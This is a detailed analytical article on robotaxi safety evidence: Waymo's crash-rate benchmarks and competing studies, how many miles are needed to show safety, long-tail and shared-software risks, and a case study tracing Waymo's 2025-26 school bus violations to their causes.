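Waymo's method of counting these crashes slightly favors its own cars. Waymo requests the police report only if its own filing lists an alleged serious injury or death, and then counts the crash only if the police graded an injury as incapacitating or fatal. A human driver's crash is counted on the police grade alone. Waymo also lists a case as unknown until the police report arrives, so the count for the latest months may be incomplete. If Waymo's count missed three crashes because of these rules, the reduction would be 90 percent.

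The results have been stable as the mileage has grown. Kusano and colleagues (2024), a Waymo team, found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. Their second comparison, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. For serious injuries, Waymo reported a reduction of 92 percent in an earlier update and 94 percent for the period to March (Waymo, 2026).

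The reduction differs a great deal between types of crash. These are the main types among crashes with any reported injury:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
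| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The biggest reductions are in crashes that a driver can usually prevent, such as hitting cross traffic after running a red light or leaving the road. Front-to-rear crashes have the smallest reduction and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably ran into the robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues looked at 15 front-to-rear crashes between a driverless Waymo and one other vehicle, and the Waymo was in front in 13 of them.

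Waymo's (2026) public announcement of these figures overstates what they show. It turns an estimated 841 fewer injury crashes into "at least 841 people" who avoided injury. The estimate could be too high or too low, and Waymo explains in its own methodology that nobody can count injured people from the federal reports, because they record only the worst injury in each crash.

### What other studies found

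Teoh and colleagues took the opposite approach to unreported crashes. They left the police records unadjusted and limited the robotaxi data to crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. All three authors coded the narratives, and at least two had to agree on each case. Of the 736 incidents, 159 (22 percent) met this standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos.

Over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). Deciding which crashes were reportable was subjective, but the researchers were cautious and counted every "maybe" as a yes. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 39 were maybes. Without those, the reduction would have been about 88 percent.

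The two benchmarks differ most for San Francisco. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate only 35 percent lower. Their estimate is based on 25 Waymo crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 58 percent. For injury crashes, their figures give a reduction of about 76 percent, but that is based on only five Waymo crashes.

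Most of the disagreement comes from the estimates of human crash rates. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, and they don't correct it for unreported crashes or for where the robotaxis drive. Central San Francisco is surely harder to drive in than the region as a whole, and Waymo adds that California's police records miss many crashes without injuries, which would make human drivers look better in the 35 percent comparison. Still, the fivefold difference between the benchmarks is too large to treat the 90 percent as precise. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco is about 47 percent below even the lower benchmark, although Waymo's rate includes injuries too minor for Teoh and colleagues to count.

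Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't depend on police records. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims, which people file when they hold another vehicle responsible for their losses. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A later study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims, according to Waymo. Claims come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do, since a robotaxi hit from behind seldom leads to a claim against its owner. However, Waymo took part in both studies, so neither is independent evidence of its safety.

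Jang's study does not need mileage data, so it can include every company that files federal reports. It covers 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 and compares the 828 from before 2025 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. This compares the mix of crash types, so it cannot show whether automated cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

Two kinds of crash made up a smaller share of crashes among driverless cars than among human drivers under every definition that Jang tried. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the share was 23 to 46 percent of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19 to 56 percent. Both results fit Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. However, the data do not show how many left turns the cars made, so the first result could come from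 better judgment or from routes with fewer left turns. That result also depends on crash types that a language model assigned from the narratives, and there is no direct way to check the turning category against the federal data.

In rear-end crashes that caused an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind (interval 5 to 23). Among human drivers the ratio is one to one, because every rear-end crash has one vehicle in front and one behind. An automated car could get a low ratio by braking so abruptly that other drivers often hit it. Teoh and colleagues' mileage-based rates make this unlikely as a general explanation, at least for Waymo. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars about 40 percent less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, though with only 13 such crashes, the margin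 of error just includes a rate equal to the human one.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo employees designed the benchmark and wrote the papers behind it, which is a good reason for suspicion. But the papers went through peer review, the crash data come from federal reports, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Outsiders have done so, and in 2024, partly because of their comments, Waymo began to count injuries of unknown severity. This added several crashes to its total.

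The mileage is harder to check because it comes from Waymo, and every crash rate for Waymo depends on it, including the one from IIHS. California's new quarterly mileage reports could provide a partial check if the DMV publishes them, although Waymo will write those too. But even if Waymo had driven only half the miles it reports, it would still have had 64 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. IIHS is also not completely separate from Waymo, since Teoh and Kidd helped Waymo researchers write a checklist of good practice for such studies.

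**The benchmark leaves out freeways.** The comparison is fair as long as it also leaves out Waymo's freeway driving. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so adding human freeway miles would lower the benchmark, while adding only Waymo's would unfairly favor Waymo. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Its figures therefore cover only surface streets, and they become less representative of the whole service as more trips use freeways.

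Driverless crashes are less likely to cause an injury partly because many of the cars are empty. In the crash data from both Teoh and colleagues and Jang, about half of the driverless cars had no one aboard. In Jang's data, 66 percent of the human crashes caused an injury, compared with 28 percent of the driverless ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity.

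Jang's 42 percent figure is about how bad crashes are once they happen, so it doesn't mean that empty cars explain 42 percent of Waymo's lower injury rate. As a rough correction, if all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as Jang's crashes with passengers did, its injury rate would rise by just over half, and the reduction would shrink from 82 to about 72 percent. Waymo's best counterargument is that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82 percent, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

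**Waymo's cars are newer than the average car.** New cars have features such as automatic emergency braking, which prevent some crashes whoever is driving. The later Swiss Re study therefore also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims. The cars' age seems to explain only a small part of the difference.

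The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers because it represents driving as it is now. It is useful for estimating how many injuries a fleet prevents, but not for comparing a robotaxi with an attentive person. Nobody has a good crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and watching the road.

### Why other operators have no crash rate

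NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that no other major robotaxi operator does.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox from 2021 to 2024, including those with a safety driver. Comparing these counts with human drivers requires knowing how far each fleet drove. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, a fleet would have 10 crashes in about 2.5 million miles. Zoox's crash rate would be far below the human rate if it drove 10 million miles, but far above it if it drove 1 million.

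Cruise's record shows that sorting crashes by main contributor can add little to a safety comparison. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's driverless cars were, or may have been, the main contributor to 9 of 41 police-reportable crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo's. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the two companies drove in different places at different times.

Tesla is even harder to assess, because its cars fall under two sets of reporting rules. Crashes of its driverless cars count as ADS crashes, while crashes of customers' cars using FSD (Supervised) count as level 2 crashes, which manufacturers have to report in fewer circumstances. NHTSA also warns that manufacturers may never learn of some level 2 crashes, because the cars are privately owned and may send back little data. A combined total of the two sets of reports would therefore be meaningless. The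 Cybercab service also started too late to appear in Jang's data.

Jang's results provide limited evidence about the smaller companies as a group. With the largest operator excluded, automated cars still rear-ended other vehicles less often than other vehicles rear-ended them, about 14 times for every 100, but the interval for that estimate runs from 0 to 45. In 2026 IIHS asked NHTSA to require standardized mileage reports from all companies, which would improve these comparisons more than any better method would.

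### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's comparison leaves out collisions in which nothing touched the robotaxi, even if the robotaxi helped cause them. This is reasonable because police records do not count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. But if a robotaxi stops for no reason and the two cars behind it collide with each other, Waymo may have to report the crash to NHTSA even though its crash rate excludes it.

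Pooling many miles also hides differences between software versions. Waymo's figures combine results from every version it has used without a driver since 2020. If an update made the cars worse at one rare task, a few extra crashes would hardly change an average over 271 million miles. Deaths are too rare to compare separately even over that many miles, and Waymo does not publish such a comparison.

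The largest omission from crash rates is every mistake that doesn't lead to a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus while no child is crossing. That trip only adds a mile or two to the company's total miles without a crash. If Waymo's cars had made one such mistake in every 10,000 miles, they would have made about 27,000 by June 2026, without changing any crash rate in this section.

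## How many miles are enough

A clean record limits how common an event can be, even though nobody can calculate a rate for an event that has not happened yet. The limit depends on how much exposure the record covers, and miles are a poor measure of exposure for many elementary errors.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an event happens at random, on average r times per mile, and one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a single event is then e^(−rn), so a high rate makes a clean record unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5 percent chance. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 and solving for r gives the limit:

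r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A company with no events in 1 million miles can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below 3 events per million miles. If the rate were higher, the fleet would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of driving that far without an event. This shortcut is called the rule of three.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from the report. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded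 that test driving alone could not prove safety before release.

Waymo now covers that distance in about 16 months. Its total rose from just over 220 million miles at the end of March to 271 million three months later (Waymo, 2026). But it drove those miles after release, with members of the public in its cars and in the traffic around them.

The target also moves with the human death rate:

- NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. That raises the requirement to 294 million miles.
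- For the whole of 2025, NHTSA estimated 1.10, which gives 272 million miles.
- NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council, puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.12. That gives 267 million miles.

Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271 million miles would be enough to pass the test only at the last of these three rates.

### Three fatal crashes

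Waymo's driverless cars had been involved in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, according to Westword, a Denver newspaper. All three Waymos were empty, and none appears to have been at fault.

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A fast-moving car ran into a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light. Highways News' *San Francisco* reports that it struck six vehicles, including a Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the others.
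- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot, according to Waymo's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The impact threw the motorcyclist into the path of another car, as Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* explains.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an oncoming Waymo. The Waymo had detected him from about 150 feet away and slowed from 24 to 5 mph before he struck its side, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

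The national death rate includes every death, whoever caused it, so a like-for-like comparison has to include these crashes too. Waymo's 271 million miles cover the San Francisco and Tempe crashes but not the Dallas crash, which happened after June and in a city the total excludes.

Once there has been a fatal crash, 3/n no longer applies. The limit becomes the rate at which a fleet would have that many fatal crashes or fewer only 5 percent of the time. (It is one-sided, so it is a little lower than the upper end of the two-sided interval for serious injuries in the previous section.)

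| Fatal crashes so far | Upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.02 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / n | 294 million |
| 1 | 4.74 / n | 465 million |
| 2 | 6.30 / n | 617 million |
| 3 | 7.75 / n | 760 million |

Two fatal crashes in 271 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, which is lower than the national figure of 1.02. But the upper limit is 2.3, more than twice the national figure. Reaching 617 million miles would be enough only if Waymo had no more fatal crashes, and it will probably have more. If they continued at 0.74 per 100 million miles, it would take roughly 3.6 billion miles to show that the rate is below the national figure.

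Estimates of the miles needed are often in the billions. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement. It criticizes the models behind such estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small counts, and proposes a method designed for zero to ten fatal crashes.

One could instead count only the fatal crashes that a Waymo caused. There were none in 271 million miles, which gives an upper limit of 1.10 per 100 million miles. But the human benchmark must then also exclude drivers who were merely hit. Few fatal crashes have more than one driver mainly to blame, and some have none, so the rate of fatal crashes that drivers cause is probably a little below the death rate. Waymo's upper limit is close to that rate but not yet below it.

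The national rate is a rough comparison. It includes rural roads and freeways, and it is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because every fatal crash involving one of its cars counts against the fleet, even though a single death may involve several drivers. The count of fatal crashes may also have risen, since a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix on 16 November and one person was taken to hospital with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. For now, the case that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers rests on injuries, which are common enough to compare, and not on deaths.

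### Counting encounters instead of miles

An elementary error is most naturally measured per encounter. If a car wrongly passes a stopped school bus with probability p each time it meets one, the chance of n correct stops in a row is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, we need 0.999^n to be at most 0.05, which takes ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), or 2,995 encounters without a violation. A single violation raises the requirement to about 4,740 encounters.

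Converting this into miles requires knowing how often a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus, and none of the public records described earlier contains that figure. We can guess once every 10,000 miles, though a robotaxi that drives mostly at night or in the school holidays would meet far fewer. At that rate, 2,995 encounters would take about 30 million miles, which Waymo's whole fleet drives in less than eight weeks. They would take about 3 million miles at one encounter per 1,000 miles, and about 300 million at one per 100,000, which is more than Waymo's total mileage.

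A fleet can drive thirty million miles and still have few encounters in a given city or of a given kind. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026. At the assumed rate, that is about 860 encounters, and even a perfect record would only show that its cars pass fewer than 1 in 290 buses there. Now suppose that one encounter in 50 is hard, such as when a bus comes into view just as the car finishes a turn. Waymo's 271 million miles would contain only about 540 of these, and it would take 1.5 billion miles to collect 2,995.

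Repeated encounters may also add little evidence. If robotaxis meet the same bus at the same stop every morning, stopping correctly for the hundredth time is hardly a new test. A target of 1 illegal pass per 1,000 encounters is also modest, since it would still allow about 27 illegal passes over Waymo's total mileage.

### The long tail in numbers

Engineers know to count school buses, but much of the long tail consists of situations that nobody listed in advance. A simple model shows why driving more miles is a slow way to find them.

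Suppose there are 100 types of situation that each occur once per million miles, 1,000 types that each occur once per 10 million, 10,000 that each occur once per 100 million, and 100,000 that each occur once per billion. Each group then produces one situation every 10,000 miles on average, so a car meets a situation from one of the four groups about every 2,500 miles. If a type occurs once every m miles on average, the chance of never meeting it in T miles is e^(−T/m).

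| Miles driven | Types never met, out of 111,100 | Average distance to the next situation of a type never met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 110,700 | 3,070 miles |
| 10 million | 108,400 | 4,420 miles |
| 100 million | 94,200 | 7,860 miles |
| 1 billion | 36,800 | 27,200 miles |

As a fleet's total driving grows from 10 million to 100 million miles, the rate at which it meets unfamiliar situations falls by less than half. If it then drove another 51 million miles, as Waymo does in a quarter, it would meet about 6,000 new types of situation, most of them harmless. The larger improvement in the last row is partly artificial, because the model leaves out situations rarer than once per billion miles, which surely occur in real traffic.

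Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that if most surprises come from a very large number of very rare types, a company that finds and fixes them one at a time gets diminishing returns. In the model, a fix for one of the rarest types prevents one problem per billion miles. After 100 million miles, the fleet still meets types of situation that are new to it about 127,000 times per billion miles, so the company could fix every case it finds and hardly change the rate of surprises.

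The most questionable assumption in this argument is that each fix covers only one type of situation. Training a driving system on a few hundred odd lane closures may improve how it handles thousands of others, because cones, barriers and workers appear in all of them. If each fix also covered 99 related types, 1,000 fixes could cover the 100,000 rarest types. A car can also often stay safe in a scene it doesn't understand by slowing down.

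Waymo's record fits both views. Waymo argues that its crash rates would be higher if its cars could not handle the challenging situations that people meet, and those rates have stayed low as it entered new cities. This is good evidence of generalization in situations that lead to crashes, but little evidence about violations that don't. However, the reduction in injury crashes has hardly grown since the first 7.1 million miles. Diminishing returns could explain that, but so could harder streets or the large share of crashes in which another driver hits the robotaxi.

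A developer can test how far a fix carries over to related situations by leaving some of them out of the training data and checking whether the car handles them.

### Why old miles count for less

All of these calculations assume that the same system drove every mile under similar conditions. A software release breaks that assumption, because a change that improves one behaviour can damage another. One such release caused Waymo's school bus errors. A new city can have different road layouts and driving habits. A new type of road can make most of the old experience irrelevant, as when California ordered Waymo off its freeways in November 2026 after trouble in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

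Throwing away all the old data after every change would leave most releases with almost no evidence. Waymo pools data across versions for this reason, and points out that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Pooled data can be used to measure how safe the service has been, but judging the current release also requires deciding how much of the old data still applies.

Bayesian methods make that decision explicit by starting from a stated degree of belief and updating it with new data. Suppose a safety assessor is 95 percent sure that the old software passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses, and 90 percent sure that the new release is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5 + 10 = 15 percent, so the assessor can be at least 85 percent sure that the new release meets the target. More miles with the old software could reduce the 5 percent,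 but reducing the 10 percent requires evidence about the change itself, such as results from rerunning recorded bus encounters with the new software or driving new ones.

Insurers have a related method called credibility theory, which they use to set prices for customers with short records. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied it to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. In its basic form, the estimate for a city is a weighted average:

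estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate, where Z = n / (n + K)

Here n is the number of miles driven in the city, and K is the random variation within cities divided by the true variation between them. If cities really differ a lot, K is small and a city's own record soon dominates the estimate.

Phoenix had 2.9 reported crashes per million miles and a Z of 0.46, so its estimate moved slightly over halfway to the average of 5.6, to 4.4. Austin had 10.2 crashes per million miles but far less driving, so its Z was only 0.12 and its estimate fell to 6.1. These weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, which is how much driving a city needs before its own record counts for half of the estimate. Atlanta and Austin were both far short of that in June 2026.

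Jang then built a larger model that also accounts for software versions and borrows more data from cities with similar streets. Partial borrowing predicted a left-out city's crashes much better than treating all the cities as identical. But with only four cities, borrowing by similarity did no better than treating the cities as interchangeable, and Jang's simulations suggest that reliably showing a benefit would take about 12 cities.

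The predictions for new cities need particular caution. For Miami, the model gives 0.7 crashes per million miles, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 11.3. The upper end is about 250 times the lower, so experience in other cities does very little to narrow the prediction. The central estimate also looks too low, since no city in the data had a rate below 2.9. This is probably because it describes an average software version. The version involved in most of the crashes has an estimated rate about six times higher, which would bring Miami's figure to around 4. Waymo publishes its mileage by place but not by software version, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate for any one version.

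Borrowing also assumes that the model measures the right kind of similarity. Jang compares cities by features such as intersections, population density, land use and past crashes. These features are sensible for pricing collisions, but two cities with nearly identical street grids may close lanes differently or have different rules for stopping at a school bus. A car that relies on local practices it learned in one city could make mistakes in the other.

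### One flaw in every car

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes independently, but driverless cars share their software, so the same flaw can be in every car. In January 2026, NHTSA estimated that 3,067 cars used Waymo's fifth-generation driving system.

If 3,000 human drivers meet an unfamiliar road sign on the same day, and each has a 1 percent chance of misreading it, about 30 will get it wrong, and the number will almost always be between 15 and 45. If 3,000 robotaxis run the same software, and there is a 1 percent chance that the software misreads the sign, the expected number of mistakes is still 30, but the actual number is either zero or 3,000. Real software flaws fall somewhere between these two cases, because light, position and traffic vary from car to car.

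Two fleets with the same average error rate can pose very different risks if one fleet's errors happen all at once. A city can cope with a few cars stopping in the wrong place each day, but not easily with hundreds stopping within the same hour. In April 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, including on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have resulted.

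Shared flaws also make the usual confidence intervals too narrow. The intervals in this section and the last treat each crash as independent, but if one flaw causes ten crashes, those ten are closer to a single event. This matters little for Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes, which is based on crashes of many types over several years, but it matters more for rare outcomes and new releases.

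Sharing software also has a large advantage: when one car reveals a flaw, the company can correct it in all of them, often before most of the fleet has met the situation. Nobody can do that for human drivers, and each generation repeats the same mistakes. But this only helps if somebody notices the flaw and the correction works.

For failures that a bad update could cause across the whole fleet, exposure should be counted in releases rather than miles or encounters. If a company had issued 50 releases without such a failure, we could conclude from the rule of three only that the chance per release was below about 6 percent, no matter how many million miles the cars had driven.

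## How to trace an error to its cause: stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. These errors are unusually well documented. Cameras on the buses filmed them and federal regulators published much of the correspondence, so outsiders can trace what the cars did to the part of the system that failed. Waymo's official explanation seems correct for some incidents, but it leaves many others unexplained.

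### The law and the first reports

A school bus loading or unloading children flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side. Some buses also extend a crossing control arm, a bar at the front bumper that makes children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them. All 50 states require traffic to halt for a stopped bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Texas law also requires drivers to remain stopped, so a car that pauses and then drives on still breaks the law.

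The problem became public through a video from Atlanta. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street facing the right side of a stopped bus. It stopped, steered right to avoid the bus's front corner, turned left across the front, and then drove along the bus's left side. It passed the crossing control arm, near children getting off, and then the stop arm. This account comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened federal investigation PE25013 on 17 October. NHTSA had only one report at that point but thought earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

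Waymo replied that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The stop arm is hard to see from the right side of a bus. That could explain why the car started moving, but not why it kept going past the extended arm on the other side.

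The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District to search its own footage. Its bus drivers had not reported any Waymos (FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). But the district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and they recorded 19 violations by Waymos between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*).

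One of the videos shows a Waymo driving past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. In another case, the bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute before the Waymo passed, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The signals had clearly come on early enough for the car to react.

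### The fault in the August release

Waymo explained the problem on 10 December in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. This is sensible, since a robotaxi blocking a bus should get out of the way. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this problem.

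A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September. From then on, an encounter could go like this:

1. The car approaches a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and slows down or stops for it.
2. While the car is yielding, the software concludes that the car may be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle. The new prediction method causes this mistake.
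3. The feature for priority vehicles then calls for the car to move.
4. The software gives moving priority over waiting for the bus to switch off its signals, and the car drives on.

In these cases the car had already begun to yield, so it had recognized the bus, and the fault must lie after perception. The car wrongly predicted that the bus was about to drive off, even though its stop arm was out. The planner then ranked keeping out of the way above staying stopped. Correcting either error would have prevented the failure, since the two goals conflicted only because the prediction was wrong. The planner probably had the wrong priority before August, but the old prediction method seldom or never exposed it.

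With the remedy, the software should no longer prioritize clearing the way over waiting for a school bus whose signals are on. Waymo does not say whether it also corrected the prediction. If it did not, the software may still wrongly predict what a waiting bus will do, which could cause problems in situations the new priority does not cover.

Waymo's monitoring had detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but it may be a separate event, because the Atlanta car stopped and the recall report doesn't identify the city. Engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule.

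### Violations that the recall does not explain

The recall report links 12 citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so even if all 12 citations came from Austin, seven violations there remain unexplained.

The dates also suggest other causes. Austin's count begins about a month before the August release reached most of the fleet, and Education Week (2026) reports nine incidents in Atlanta since May. Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing stopped buses, which suggests that cars were already passing them before the increase, but less often.

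Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the videos show many of the cars not visibly stopping or even slowing down, and one stopping only when it was almost past the bus. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, also says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that some cars paused and then drove on, as if at a stop sign, while others did not stop at all.

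What a car does before it passes the bus is a useful clue to the cause:

| What the video shows | Where the fault may lie |
|---|---|
| The car stops or slows for the bus, then drives on while the signals are still active | Prediction or planning, as in the recall, or bad advice from a remote worker |
| The car never slows down | Perception missed the bus or its signals, or the planner did not apply the rule |
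| The car stops late, beside the bus | Late detection, or a planner that chose the wrong place to stop |

Outsiders can rarely trace an error further than this. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, dated 3 December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to provide video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for nearby road users. With those records, an investigator could check whether the software had recognized the bus, what it predicted the bus would do, and why the car moved. Waymo had until 20 January to answer, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, but its answer does not appear to be public.

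One hint that perception was part of the problem comes from early December, when Waymo spent four hours in an Austin school district parking lot testing two cars with seven buses from different manufacturers. Koopman reports that Waymo told a local television station it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". If the only fault had been a wrong priority, Waymo would have had little reason to study the lights.

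Koopman also speculates that the errors came from a switch to end-to-end machine learning, which can make unusual cases harder to correct. The recall report mentions only a new prediction method, which does not confirm his explanation.

### The remote worker's mistake

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has described one of the later violations. It happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, on a 35 mph Austin street with two through lanes in each direction and no divider. A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

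According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which a person advises the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed the bus before the remote worker, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo and the driver behind it then passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and nobody crashed.

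This failure differed from the one in the recall. The software had stopped the car and, because its confidence was too low to proceed without help, sent a human the right question, but the human gave the wrong answer. Changing how the car ranks its goals would not have helped, because the car now had false information about the signals.

Waymo's design also contributed to the error, because it let one wrong answer from the worker send the car past a bus that was still signalling. The software could have kept the car stationary until the stop arms folded in, or asked a second person. The car was empty, so waiting would have caused little inconvenience. The NTSB has not said why the worker answered "No". The picture may have been poor or delayed, or the worker may have been careless, and each would need a different remedy.

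The Waymo should have waited, as an attentive driver would have, even though five human drivers didn't. But their failure to wait shows that Waymo could still compare favorably with ordinary human drivers.

The NTSB's case, HWY26FH007, also covers the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. As of September 2026, the findings were still preliminary and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

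### Did the fix work?

Waymo installed the hotfix on its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, and wrote to the school district about the software updates on 5 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, reported five more violations after Waymo's message and concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". That conclusion was premature because all five happened by 14 November, before the update had reached every car, so the cars involved may still have had the old software.

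The district also demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later.

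The first violation that clearly came after the fix was on 1 December. These are the district's totals for the school year:

| Date | Violations in Austin | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | 19 | Installed on some of the cars |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 | On every affected car since 17 November |
| 14 January 2026 | 24 | Unchanged; Waymo had filed the recall on 10 December |

The December recall was the formal notice of an update that Waymo had already installed, so the violations in this table are evidence against only one fix. Koopman counts the November update and the recall as two failed fixes.

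The fix may have helped, but it did not end the violations, and there are too few counts to show whether it made any difference. Before the fix, the district recorded about 1.5 violations a week. It recorded five more between 17 November and mid-January, a period with a little over five weeks of school if we allow three weeks for holidays. At the old rate, we would expect about eight violations in that time, but even if the fix had no effect, there would be five or fewer about one time in five.

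On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened RQ26006, a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars. In a recall query, NHTSA examines whether an earlier remedy was good enough. This time it will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA states that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. It keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

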